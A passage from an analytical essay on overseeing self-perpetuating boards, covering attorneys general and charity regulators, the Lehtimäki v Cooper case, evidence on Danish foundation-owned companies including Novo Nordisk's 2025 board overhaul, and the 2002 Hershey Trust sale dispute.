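If a self-perpetuating board can go wrong for decades, somebody outside it should be able to correct it. Investors are poor candidates because they usually want money. The third view of such boards gives the job to the state. On this view, a private board may safely choose its own members because it is not the last overseer. An attorney general, charity regulator or foundation authority can enforce the purpose, and a court can order the board to comply.

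The founder sets the purpose of a charity or company, the board decides how to pursue it, and the public supervisor steps in only if the board stops pursuing it. Supporters of this arrangement therefore need not believe that officials would run the organization better than its board does. Li (2017), in *Reform of Charity Governance in China*, treats the charitable purpose as the principal and the trustees as its agents. A purpose cannot sue, so people outside the board must act for it. Li would give much of this work to those who provide the charity's resources, whereas English law long ago gave the main part to an officer of the state.

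### Why the attorney general sues

In English law the Crown protects property given to charity, much as a guardian protects a child's property. The attorney general, the government's chief legal officer, goes to court on the Crown's behalf. Lord Eldon described this protection as the King's duty in 1818, and Lady Arden quoted him in the UK Supreme Court's *Lehtimäki and others v Cooper* (2020). American states adopted the same idea, with the state replacing the Crown.

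If the trustee of a family trust steals from it, the relatives who were due the money can sue. In Arden's analysis, the people who run a charity owe their duty to its purposes, so often no one has a comparable right to sue. Donors usually keep no legal claim to the money they have given. Ordinary members of the public have no greater stake than millions of others, and if anyone could sue, a charity might spend its income defending itself against people who merely dislike its choices.

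Because most people cannot sue a charity's board, a great deal depends on the attorney general. If that official does nothing, even a strong case may never reach a judge. The law therefore makes some exceptions. Directors can sue in California, as Debra Turner did. In England a suitably qualified individual can bring a case against a charity's trustees, but needs permission from the Charity Commission or the court. *The Public-Private Nature of Charity Law in England and Canada* (Chan, 2013) describes charity law as continually balancing people's freedom to direct their own wealth against competing public interests. Rules about who may sue affect that balance, because each additional person who can take a board to court slightly reduces the board's freedom.

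### What a court can order

A court can make trustees account for the money they received and repay what they misused. It can stop a transaction with an injunction, as a Pennsylvania court did in 2002 to keep the Hershey Trust from selling its chocolate company. It can also replace the trustees. In *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), the judges removed trustees without proof of misconduct because they thought the trust could not work properly while those trustees stayed.

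Judges are reluctant to use such powers against honest people. In 1851 Lord Truro said that a court should ask whether trustees had deliberated honestly and fairly, and generally not whether they had reached the right answer. English lawyers call this the non-intervention principle. Lord Eldon had already warned that prudent people would refuse to become trustees if courts punished honest mistakes. Arden adds that a judge may know the charity less well than the people who run it.

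This restraint protects exactly the boards that worry critics most, those that are honest but wrong.

Sometimes the problem is the purpose rather than the trustees. Suppose a founder leaves money for a hospital treating one disease, and doctors later eliminate the disease. The trustees or the attorney general can then ask the court to apply cy-près. If they show that the old purpose has failed or no longer makes good use of the money, the court approves a scheme, a document that sets a new purpose reasonably close to the old one. If the gift could never have worked, the court also asks whether the founder had a general wish to benefit charity. Without such a wish, the money normally goes back to the founder's estate. Judges have readily found one, often "on a flimsy pretext", as Lord Simonds complained in 1948.

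A fund can also outgrow its purpose. If the hospital's endowment earns fifty times what the hospital can use, English law lets the court put the excess to another use. The court can also change how a charity is administered without changing its purpose. The founder of the J W Laing Trust had required its trustees to distribute all the capital within ten years of his death, and in 1984 a judge released them from the deadline.

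Cy-près therefore lets a court rewrite a purpose as well as enforce it. As a safeguard, the board must first persuade the court that the old purpose is no longer suitable. Preferring a different one is not enough.

### American states, England and Denmark

In the United States, a state attorney general usually has to find out about a problem and then sue. This is harder in states such as California, where the board of a charitable corporation can adopt a new charitable purpose by its own vote. Attorneys general have more influence when a board needs their cooperation. For example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

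England has a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission, alongside the attorney general and the courts. A charitable company cannot legally change its purposes without the Commission's prior written consent. Until Parliament changed the law in 1960, such a company could alter its purposes and then treat its charitable assets as general funds. Certain payments to directors also need the Commission's consent. The Commission can remove trustees for serious failures, but the Charities Act generally forbids it to act as a trustee or to take part in running a charity.

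Denmark's Foundation Authority can act without first winning a lawsuit. The European Law Institute says the Authority has particularly extensive powers but uses them sparingly. In practice, the main outside check is the auditor, who reviews the accounts and whether the board complies with the law and the charter. Anyone can ask to see the correspondence between a foundation and the Authority, except for personal information and business secrets.

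The most useful difference may be that English and Danish boards need an official's approval before they change a purpose. That official learns of the change in advance, while one who can only sue may find out years later. But a board doesn't need approval if it drifts from its purpose without formally changing it.

### A deciding vote at a $4 billion charity

*Lehtimäki v Cooper* tested whether, and how far, a court can overrule one person who is acting honestly. Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper founded the Children's Investment Fund Foundation in 2002 to help children in developing countries. It has assets of more than $4 billion. When their marriage broke down, the charity became difficult to manage. They agreed that Cooper would leave and that the foundation would give $360 million to her new charity, Big Win Philanthropy. Hohn and Cooper also each promised Big Win $40 million.

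Company law treated the grant as a payment for Cooper's loss of office, so the foundation's members had to approve it. Two of the three members, Hohn and Cooper, had conflicts of interest and agreed not to vote, which left the decision to the third, an economist named Marko Lehtimäki.

The Charity Commission authorised the foundation to go to court but did not approve the deal itself. The trustees then handed their decision on the grant to the judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. He found that the grant was in the charity's best interests, though he accepted that a reasonable trustee could disagree. Lehtimäki did not consider himself bound by the finding. He wanted the dispute to end but worried about moving so much money to a charity with a very limited track record. Vos ordered him to vote in favour. The Court of Appeal overturned the order, and the UK Supreme Court restored it.

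The justices held that Lehtimäki had to use his vote for the charity's purposes. No English court had settled the question before, although some 33,000 registered charities are companies of the same type. The justices disagreed about why a judge could tell him how to vote. Lord Briggs, writing for three of the five, held that reasonable people could differ only until the court decided. Lehtimäki had been a party to the case and had put his views to the court, so voting against its decision would be a breach of duty. A member who could not in good conscience comply should resign.

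Arden thought this circular. Lehtimäki had promised to act in good faith, and she did not think that merely disagreeing with a judge put him in breach. She upheld the order as a rare exception to the non-intervention principle, because the founders' quarrel threatened the charity's existence. She also warned that Briggs's reasoning would shift power from members to trustees and courts in other charities, where such disagreements are not unusual.

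On either account a court can override an honest person's deciding vote. But the trustees had unanimously asked the court to decide. Briggs accepted that if they had approved the grant themselves, Lehtimäki could lawfully have blocked it. A self-perpetuating board whose members agree has no reason to ask a judge to decide, so the case gives a supervisor little help against such a board. The case matters more when a board is split, because, as Briggs noted, where trustees must act unanimously and can't agree, even one of them can ask a court to break the deadlock.

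In the same case, Hohn's lawyer thought it would be "astonishing" to stop members from voting to make themselves directors. Arden replied that it was "wholly reasonable to say that a person must not vote for himself." The court did not decide the appeal on this point. Even a firm rule against voting for oneself would do little to prevent entrenchment, since directors could still vote for one another, as Turner's colleagues did.

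### Trusts that no attorney general protects

The attorney general has a role only if the trust's purpose is charitable. A trust to keep a company independent, or to make it behave in a certain way, may not count as charitable. Where the law allows such a trust anyway, as in Delaware, an enforcer does much of what an attorney general does for a charity.

An enforcer's job is to compare what the trustees do with what the trust document requires, and to take them to court if they depart from it. The enforcer does not manage the trust or receive its money. To do the job well, the enforcer needs accounts and other information from the trustees, and enough money to pay lawyers.

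If there is no enforcer, the trustees still have duties, but it may be unclear who can enforce them. The Court of Chancery can fill the vacancy, though a judge is unlikely to learn of it unless somebody applies. An enforcer who does nothing may be worse, because the court then has no vacancy to fill.

If the trustees choose an enforcer's successor, they are choosing their own supervisor. An attorney general may be busy or political, but does not owe the job to the trustees. The weakness of an enforcer chosen by the trustees matters for Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust.

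### A European template

The European Law Institute's model law for enterprise foundations would by default put private and charitable purposes under the same supervisor. Countries that prefer not to supervise private foundations could instead require outside audits and let founders and beneficiaries sue the board.

The model law allows self-perpetuating boards. Unless the charter provides otherwise, sitting members would choose new ones by majority vote for renewable five-year terms. A board would need at least three members so that they could monitor one another. The company's executives and directors could not appoint members. A member who resigned would have to give the supervisor reasons, which is an easy way for the supervisor to learn of problems that the other members would rather not disclose.

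Each year the foundation would send the supervisor an audited financial report, and its annual report would list transactions with insiders. Anyone with a legitimate interest could ask for an investigation. If the supervisor found a breach of the law or the charter, it would first tell the board to correct it. If the board did not, the supervisor could issue warnings and penalties, send in an independent expert at the foundation's expense, sue board members on the foundation's behalf or cancel unlawful decisions. It could remove board members only for severe misconduct, after other measures had failed.

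The supervisor could review a business decision only if the board had clearly insufficient information or acted on improper considerations. Foundation authorities in Europe already tend to apply a similar limit, checking fully whether grants fit the foundation's purpose but leaving business judgement to the board. That works well enough for a foundation that exists to fund research, since its grants show whether it is doing so. But when a custodian's purpose concerns how its company behaves, the decisions that matter most are business decisions, which the supervisor could rarely review.

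The drafters acknowledge that self-elected boards raise a real accountability problem, but they prefer to deal with it mainly inside the foundation. They fear that politicians could use a strong authority to control or expropriate foundations, and that slow officials could delay urgent business decisions. These fears are reasonable, but foundations that such a law might govern, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation and those behind Carlsberg and Lundbeck, helped fund the work. The model law would also have experienced foundation board members draft the code of good practice that boards report against.

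### Who supervises the supervisor?

Critics reply that a supervisor like this will miss most of what goes wrong. American attorneys general also handle consumer fraud and the state's own lawsuits, and charities are rarely their priority. Officials mostly know what boards, auditors and complainants tell them. A board that drifts slowly from its purpose while filing accurate accounts gives them little reason to look, and even if they look, the non-intervention principle protects the board's honest mistakes.

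Supervisors also have their own interests. Voters elect the attorney general in most American states, and a candidate may gain more from fighting an unpopular charity than from quietly correcting a popular one. In England the attorney general is a member of the government. Chan examines how governments that are cutting back the welfare state may co-opt charities' resources. Li's account of the problems in governing charities includes the temptations supervisors face and the harm that outside intervention can do. It seems to follow that the supervisor needs a supervisor too, which leads to the same regress.

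The best reply is that control of the last body in the chain matters less when that body has limited powers. A politician who controlled an agency that could set a foundation's purpose could order the foundation to move its company's factories to a marginal constituency. If the agency could only enforce the existing purpose, it would have to persuade a court that the founder's charter required the move. The politician could more easily make the agency do nothing, but that would leave the foundation roughly where it would have been without a supervisor. The politician could also use the agency to harass the board with investigations, which would do real harm, though less than taking over the foundation.

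A public supervisor makes the last overseer less dangerous, though it leaves open who oversees the supervisor. The board can act but is not free to change the company's purpose, because a supervisor with no power to run the company can object. Diverting the company to a different purpose therefore usually requires the board to stray and the supervisor to fail to notice or to act. Those two failures are less likely to coincide if different people choose the board and the supervisor.

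The line between enforcing a purpose and setting one is not always clear. The European Law Institute's model law would let the supervisor amend a foundation's purpose without the board's request in extraordinary cases where the need was obvious. Many European countries already allow something similar. Cy-près gives courts a comparable power, and when a board needs an attorney general's cooperation, the attorney general can bargain for changes that no judge has ordered.

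Vague purposes further blur the line between enforcing a purpose and setting one. A court can tell whether trustees have closed a school they were supposed to run. It would be much harder for a court to tell whether a company has developed AI for the long-term good of humanity, since informed people disagree about what that requires. A supervisor enforcing such a purpose will seldom correct anything if it defers to the board's reading, and it is close to setting the purpose itself if it imposes its own.

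## Whether companies do well under self-chosen custodians: Denmark and Novo Nordisk

Economists would expect a company to do badly when its overseers choose one another, cannot be dismissed by outsiders, and earn the same whether the company grows or shrinks. Denmark is the best place to check, because enterprise foundations control a quarter of its 100 largest companies, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). Members of the foundation boards in the study earned a little over $13,000 a year on average, and none of it depended on the company's profits.

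### Profits, growth and survival

Most of the research measures profitability by return on assets, a company's yearly profit as a percentage of the value of everything it owns. Thomsen's 2018 review covers the main Danish studies, many of which he co-wrote. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) looks at listed companies in more than 40 countries.

| Companies studied | Comparison group | Profitability of foundation-owned companies |
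|---|---|---|
| From the 300 largest non-financial Danish companies, 1982–92 | Investor-owned and family-owned companies | No significant difference |
| 171 listed Danish companies, 20 of them foundation-owned, 1996–99 | The other listed companies | About the same |
| Danish and Swedish foundation-owned companies, 2003–09 | Listed Nordic companies | Higher if listed, lower if unlisted |
| All Danish foundation-owned companies, 2000–12 | Other Danish companies | Lower overall, but higher among large companies |
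| 296 listed companies worldwide, 97 of them foundation-owned, 2001–20 | Family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size and industry | Higher by 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points |

On average, large companies seem to lose little or no profitability under foundation control, while small ones may lose some. The international study gives the most favourable result, but Schröder and Thomsen claim only that foundation ownership can compete with other kinds.

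Foundation-owned companies differ more clearly from other companies in how they behave. They borrow less, have steadier earnings, and survive longer. They also grow more slowly. In the Danish data for 2000 to 2012, their sales grew 4.8 percent a year, compared with 6.7 percent at other companies. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid large acquisitions because issuing new shares to pay for them would dilute the foundations' control, and because they dislike borrowing.

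Foundation-owned companies also keep their managers longer. About 6.5 percent of the chief executives in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample left each year, compared with 17 percent in an American study they cite. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, treat such habits as evidence of long-term governance. They may be right, but tenures can be long either because boards patiently back good managers or because they can't bring themselves to dismiss bad ones. Survival is also ambiguous evidence, since a company may last because its foundation refuses to sell it, even to a buyer who would run it better.

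Thomsen reports that researchers found no difference in performance between foundations whose boards elect themselves and those with members appointed from outside. If anything, the self-elected boards did slightly better. Outside appointment also has risks. In Italy, where local authorities directly or indirectly choose most board members of the foundations that own banks, those banks have had more bad loans than others.

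German evidence is less favourable. Draheim and Franke found significantly lower returns on shareholders' money in foundation-owned companies than in similar firms, perhaps partly because the foundation-owned companies employed more people and borrowed less. Another German study found that share prices tended to rise when a foundation announced that it was reducing its stake. To his credit, Thomsen includes both results in his review despite his close ties to the institutions he studies. Sanders and Thomsen's *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective* lists him as Novo Nordisk Foundation Professor. That foundation supported his work on the international study, and the foundations behind Carlsberg and Lundbeck supported the study itself.

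### Why the comparison may flatter foundations

Founders decide which companies to give to a foundation, and few would want to preserve a failing one permanently. A company that was highly profitable when its founder gave it away might stay profitable for years under any owner.

Hansmann and Thomsen answer that the companies in their sample had been under foundations for about four decades on average, long enough for most head starts to disappear. Schröder and Thomsen make the same argument from an average of 44 years. This addresses the head start fairly well, but not the companies that failed in the meantime. Hansmann and Thomsen chose companies above a certain size in 2006, so their sample could not include a company that had collapsed in 1995.

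Suppose founders give 100 companies to foundations, and half earn 8 percent a year and half earn 2 percent. The average is 5 percent. If 30 of the weaker companies fail or change hands before a researcher studies the group, the average of the remaining 70 is about 6.3 percent, though no company has improved.

Such a sample can miss failures like those of Denmark's savings banks. A 1988 law let savings associations become share companies controlled by foundations. Seventeen did, and only six of them survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and in the public scandal that followed, foundation boards took part of the blame for monitoring the banks poorly. Hansmann and Thomsen left banks out of their main sample, chiefly for accounting reasons, but they discuss these failures. They suspect that the boards monitored poorly because they lacked the example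 of an admired founder. A simpler explanation is that the law had a bank's board appoint a majority of the foundation's board from among its own members, so the bank's directors were choosing themselves as its supervisors. The Danish parliament abolished that rule in 2011.

The comparison group loses companies as well. Foreign buyers often acquire highly profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the data. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in the data.

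A high rate of return can also mean that a company is turning down good investments. If capital costs 7 percent, a company that takes on a project earning 15 percent and rejects an equally large one earning 10 percent has a higher average return than a company that takes both, but it makes less money. Foundation-owned companies may be especially prone to this because they find it harder to raise capital without giving up control.

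Kuhn and Thomsen avoided some of these problems by following the same companies before and after a foundation took over. They compared these companies with similar ones that did not move to foundation ownership and found no significant change in performance. Such moves are rare, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, their result fits the rest of the Danish evidence better than any claim that foundations make companies much better or much worse.

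### Distance between the foundation and the company

Some foundations are hardly distinguishable from the company they own. The same people sit on both boards, and the foundation has no office or staff. Others have their own board, employees and building. Hansmann and Thomsen asked whether this matters, using 110 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008. An earlier version of the study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called the separation "managerial distance". The later version measures it with an index that gives a foundation one point for each of these conditions:

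- No more than two members of the foundation's board sit on the company's board.
- Private outside investors own part of the company.
- Outside investors own part of the company through shares that trade on a stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose.

The highest possible score is five, because a company cannot meet both conditions about outside investors. The idea is that a foundation's board will judge the company more objectively if it isn't judging itself. A share price, or a second company to compare with the first, makes poor results harder to ignore. A charitable purpose gives the board a reason to want profits, because it has something to spend them on.

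The average score was 2.1. Each extra point went with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, which is a lot when the average return was 5 percent. Companies that shared no more than two board members with their foundation earned 6.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for the rest. Complete separation was not the best arrangement, however. Returns were highest when some members of the foundation's board, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. On a typical board of six, that means one person. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that such a board is independent but still well informed. Many foundations did the opposite, and 39 percent had exactly the same people on both boards. (OpenAI's nonprofit and its company also share most of their directors.)

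Foundations with higher scores were more likely to get a new chief executive in a given year, especially when profits were low. This suggests one way distance might help, though the data do not separate dismissals from retirements.

Profits could also create distance, since a profitable company can more easily list its shares, attract outside directors and pay for a second office. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated the 1998 index for 84 of the companies. The 1998 scores predicted profitability in 2003 to 2008, but high profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores later. This is decent evidence against the reverse explanation, although a single year's profit is a noisy measure. It does not rule out a common cause. A founder who built a well-run company may also have set up a well-run foundation, and both may have stayed that way.

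When Hansmann and Thomsen looked only at changes within each company over time, the relationship was far from significant. They give this result little weight because boards barely changed during the period. That is fair, but it means the finding depends on comparisons between different companies. They also could not show which items in the index mattered. When they tested the items together, only private outside ownership had a detectable effect of its own, and that effect was weak. The item about listed shares now looks doubtful, because Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies earned about 3.4 percentage points less than similar unlisted ones.

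The part about overlapping boards is more convincing because it fits the reason for having a separate overseer and the failures of the savings banks. Most boards in the study chose their own members, whatever their score. If the finding is right, a custodian's separation from the company's managers affects profits even where its members all choose their own successors.

### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls its company

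Danish foundation boards cannot freely choose all their successors, because the law lets the company's non-managerial employees elect a third of the members. This right covers the Novo Nordisk Foundation, but employees elsewhere seldom use it. Hansmann and Thomsen found employee-elected members on only 21 percent of foundation boards. Such members make a board less self-perpetuating, but they are not fully independent, since they work for the company that the foundation oversees. Employees also elect members of the company's own board, and Novo Nordisk had four such members in 2025.

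The foundation can control Novo Nordisk without owning most of it because the company, like many in Denmark, has two classes of shares with different voting rights. Suppose a company has 100 shares of equal value. A foundation holds 25 of them, with ten votes each, and investors hold the other 75, with one vote each. The foundation owns a quarter of the capital but has 250 of the 325 votes, or about 77 percent. Novo Nordisk's figures are similar. The news site Parameter reports that the foundation holds over 25 percent of the shares and over 70 percent of the votes.

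Outside investors can therefore vote against the foundation's candidates for the company's board but can't defeat them. They can also sell their shares, which lowers the price but doesn't threaten the foundation's control. Thomsen notes that institutional investors have for some time refused to buy new share issues of this kind, so a founder today would find the arrangement harder to copy.

### The overhaul of 2025

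Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy and the diabetes drug Ozempic, whose success made it the most valuable company in Europe for a time. By October 2025 its shares had fallen by more than 40 percent in a year, and it had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. Mike Doustdar had replaced Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen as chief executive that August.

The company's board, chaired by Helge Lund, proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation's board wanted a much larger change. On 21 October, Bloomberg Law's *Novo Chairman to Step Down in Board Rift Over Pace of Change* (2025) reported that Lund would leave and that Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, would replace him.

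Lund and six other independent directors, including the vice chair, announced that they would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting in November. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025) lists the five directors who stayed. Four represented the employees, and the fifth was Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, which manages the foundation's investments. Every director who was neither an employee nor connected to the foundation was therefore leaving. The foundation did not dismiss them, but it had enough votes to replace them if they had stayed.

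Novo Holdings (2025) announced on the same day that Sørensen would step down as its chair. He remained chair of the foundation. On 14 November the shareholders elected him chair of Novo Nordisk as well, and the plan was for him to stay two or three years. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.6 percent of the company at the end of the year, abstained.

In February 2026 Novo Nordisk nominated two people with long experience in the drug industry to its board: Jan van de Winkel, who co-founded the biotechnology company Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, who had worked at Takeda and Eli Lilly. insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας* called the nominations a test of Sørensen's promise to strengthen the board's expertise, and noted that the shares had lost 49 percent in a year. In March the Norwegian fund said it would abstain again, this time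 on Sørensen's re-election, citing concerns about shareholder protection, as Chopping (2026) reported in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman*.

Later in 2026, two of Novo Nordisk's former leaders found new posts, one at Lundbeck, another Danish drug maker, and the other at the Lundbeck Foundation, which owns a large stake in it. In October, *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post* (Jæger, 2026) reported that Jørgensen would become chair of Lundbeck, probably in 2027. In November, the foundation named Karsten Munk Knudsen, Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief, as its chief executive from January, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026).

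The custodians of Denmark's large companies clearly draw on a small group of people, though neither appointment is improper and both men know the industry. One person has reached the top of both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and its company before. Sten Scheibye, who gave up his last chairmanship in September 2026, chaired each of them during his career, as Grønnemann (2026) noted in *Sten Scheibye indstiller karrieren som formand*.

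### A decisive owner or an unchecked one

The overhaul counts against the common criticism that self-perpetuating boards are idle. The foundation thought the company's directors had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market, and it replaced most of them within about a month of the public announcement. Small investors in a company without a controlling owner might have needed years to organise a vote. The foundation also had a coherent plan. BioSpace reported that the new board would support Doustdar's restructuring. Sørensen was a reasonable choice given his record, as *Harvard Business Review* ranked him the world's best-performing chief executive in 2015, when he led Novo Nordisk.

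On a less generous reading, the independent directors disagreed with the controlling shareholder about how quickly to change the board, and all of them left. Informed people could differ on that question, and independent directors are supposed to voice such disagreements. Their successors may be less willing to do so, knowing that the last directors who did are gone.

Sørensen chairing both boards is a more serious problem. The foundation is supposed to judge how well the company's board is doing. If the new strategy fails, the foundation's board members will have to judge their own chair, who may also influence whether they keep their seats. Hansmann and Thomsen's index would not capture this, because it counts how many people sit on both boards, and a person who chairs both counts the same as an ordinary member. Since 2011, Danish law has barred the chair of a savings bank from also chairing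 the foundation that controls it.

The foundation was also partly responsible for the board it blamed. It held most of the votes when those directors were elected, and Sørensen was already its chair when the company fell behind. Yet only the company's board faced consequences for the mistake, since nobody could remove the foundation's board for choosing badly.

Both readings can be true. A custodian with most of the votes can correct a company quickly, and for the same reason nobody can stop it if the correction is a mistake. The share price won't show whether this correction was a mistake for at least some years, because Novo Nordisk also faces cheap copies of its drugs and a strong competitor. Better evidence would be whether the foundation's board would remove Sørensen as the company's chair if he did poorly, or whether he leaves on schedule.

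### Why there are few American comparisons

The United States once had a fair number of foundations that controlled companies, and the Ford Foundation seems to have started out as one. The tax that now keeps most private foundations from controlling a company dates from 1969. The 20 percent limit covers the combined stake of the foundation and people closely connected with it, such as its main donors. A foundation over the limit first pays a tax of 10 percent of the value of its excess holdings, and the 200 percent rate applies only if it still hasn't sold the excess in time.

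Legislators worried that people running a foundation would focus so much on making its business succeed that they neglected its charity. They also thought such businesses could compete unfairly with those whose owners paid tax on their income. One of their examples was a foundation with controlling stakes in 26 corporations, including a large newspaper, several banks and three large hotels, mostly in one city.

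Thomsen summarises a reply by Joel Fleishman, who thought Congress should probably never have passed the rule. Fleishman argued that other parts of the law already dealt with unfair subsidies and with founders who enriched themselves. He also argued that a large foundation could set up separate offices for its business and its grants, so that neither distracted from the other.

The rule left American researchers with almost no companies of this kind to study. Thomsen found only one American company close to the Danish model, the chocolate maker Hershey. Nonprofit hospital groups have a similar structure, but they provide a very different service. The arrangements at Patagonia and OpenAI are too recent to show what happens after several generations of self-chosen successors.

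Americans therefore have to rely on evidence from a small country where business leaders tend to know one another and trust is high. Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge that social norms may partly explain why foundation ownership succeeds in Denmark. But they point out that profitability varies a good deal among Danish foundation-owned companies and that the savings banks failed under the same norms. This shows that norms aren't enough to make a foundation succeed, but they may still be necessary.

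### Profit and purpose

Whether a company's profitability is evidence that its foundation's board has been faithful depends on the foundation's purpose. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, requires the board first to secure the continuation and development of its companies on a sound business basis, and only then to spend profits on culture, science and other good causes. For a foundation with that charter, a healthy company is partial evidence that the board has followed it.

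A company's financial performance doesn't show whether its foundation supports good causes. A foundation that owns a thriving company and gives nothing away would still count as a success in a study of return on assets. Members of Congress were worried about this kind of board, which runs its business well and neglects its charity.

Lower profits can even be a sign of success for a custodian that exists to restrain its company. Suppose two drug makers could each earn 10 percent, but one earns 8 percent because its custodian turns down a profitable product it thinks is harmful. If the custodian is right, it has done its job, yet its company would rank as the worse performer in every study in the table above. If Eldar and Ørberg are right that foundations own companies like Novo Nordisk mainly for the income, the Danish data will contain few such cases.

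Some findings come closer to measuring purpose. Schröder and Thomsen report that foundation-owned companies are more likely to publish a purpose beyond profit, though publishing one costs very little. They also cite their earlier work, in which such companies had better environmental and social scores. During the financial crisis, foundation-owned companies appear to have cut fewer jobs than others. This finding is more interesting because keeping staff in a recession costs money, but the estimates are imprecise, and a particular foundation may not exist to protect jobs.

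A stronger test would examine decisions in which a custodian had to choose between its purpose and the company's profits. The Novo Nordisk overhaul did not require that choice, since the foundation and the outside investors both wanted the company to sell more drugs.

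## Whether public supervisors correct a custodian: the Hershey Trust

Denmark's Foundation Authority rarely acts against a board, so it provides little evidence of how well a public supervisor corrects one. Pennsylvania's attorneys general, by contrast, have intervened several times at the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company, first to stop the trustees from selling the company and later to limit their pay and length of service.

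### A school that controls a chocolate company

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, founded a boarding school for orphan boys in 1909. Their deed of trust required the school to be in Derry Township, Pennsylvania, which includes the town of Hershey, and reserved the trust's income for the school. Orphans from the three nearest counties had first claim on places, followed by those from the rest of Pennsylvania and then the rest of the country. In 1918, after Catherine's death, Milton gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including company shares worth $60 million. Later changes to the deed opened the school to girls, to children of every race, and to children whose parents were alive but not caring for them adequately.

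The trustee is the Hershey Trust Company, whose board elects its own members. Under the deed, the school's managers come from that board, and they direct how the trust invests and spends. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, use "the trustees" as shorthand for the members of both boards.

In 2002 the trust owned 32 percent of the chocolate company but controlled 77 percent of the votes, because some of its shares carried extra votes. A tax rule stops most American private foundations from controlling a business, but it doesn't apply to the trust, which legally counts as an organisation that supports another charity, the school. Congress seems to have created that exemption partly for Hershey.

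Few people can take the trustees to court. The school's alumni association tried, but in 2006 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that the association had no right to sue. Capital Research Center quotes the court as saying that the trust had never contemplated a "shadow board" of graduates. The ruling left the attorney general as the main outsider able to enforce the deed.

### Why the trustees wanted to sell

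By July 2002 Hershey shares made up 57 percent of the trust's $5.8 billion. Holding so much of one company is risky, and an investor can avoid most of that risk by diversifying while giving up little expected return. If ten companies have the same expected return and their fortunes are unrelated, splitting money equally among them gives the same expected return as buying only one, with a tenth of the variance. The collapse of technology shares and the scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made the trustees nervous about holding so much Hershey stock. In December 2001 the attorney general's staff, who were looking into the alumni association's complaints about conflicts of interest, reportedly urged the trustees to diversify too.

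The concentration may also have held the company back. Suppose its managers can take a certain gain of $100 or a 60 percent chance of gaining $200. The gamble is worth $120 on average, and an investor with many such holdings would want them to take it, but trustees who depend on one company may prefer the safe $100. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor at the company worried so much about the effect of cocoa prices on the trust that he rationed chocolate and built silos for cocoa beans instead of expanding to meet demand. Klick and Sitkoff partly blame this caution for the company's weak position abroad.

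The deed gave the trustees full authority over investments and did not require them to keep the company. They rejected a plan for the company to buy back some of their shares and decided to sell control of it.

### Eight weeks in 2002

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 25 July. Richard Lenny, the company's chief executive, told employees that morning with tears in his eyes. Residents feared that a buyer would close factories. Six former trustees publicly opposed the sale, including Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company. Campaigners held a rally under the slogan "Derail the Sale".

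The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was the Republican candidate for governor that November. He and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, both opposed the sale. On 6 August Fisher urged several trustees to diversify another way. They discussed it for a day and decided to continue with the sale. On 12 August he asked the Orphans' Court, the local court with authority over the trust, to require its approval for any sale, and on 23 August he asked it to forbid a sale in the meantime.

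At the hearing on 3 September, Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and then close the less efficient plants, perhaps starting with the main Hershey factory, which was nearly a century old. The trustees' investment adviser testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's, but admitted that it had always produced enough income for the school.

Fisher conceded that the trust was imprudently undiversified. But he argued that the public at large is the real beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits from a charity when it achieves its own purpose, which here was the school. Nothing in the deed obliged them to keep the company or to protect jobs in the town.

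The judge issued an injunction on 4 September. In a written opinion six days later, he found that a buyer would probably cut jobs. Because the school's income already exceeded its costs, he thought the sale "excessive and unnecessary for any foreseeable needs of the Trust". Legal experts quoted in the press expected a higher court to reverse him.

The trustees appealed and kept collecting bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, or about $89 per Hershey share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 per share. On 17 September the trustees deliberated for ten hours. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his house. Just before midnight they voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The appeal court upheld the injunction the next day by four votes to one.

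In October the judge lifted the injunction but ordered the trustees to tell the attorney general promptly if they planned to sell control again. In November Fisher announced that ten of the seventeen trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to go on with the sale. Four new members, all from central Pennsylvania, would join. By then Fisher had lost the election, despite television advertisements claiming he had saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs.

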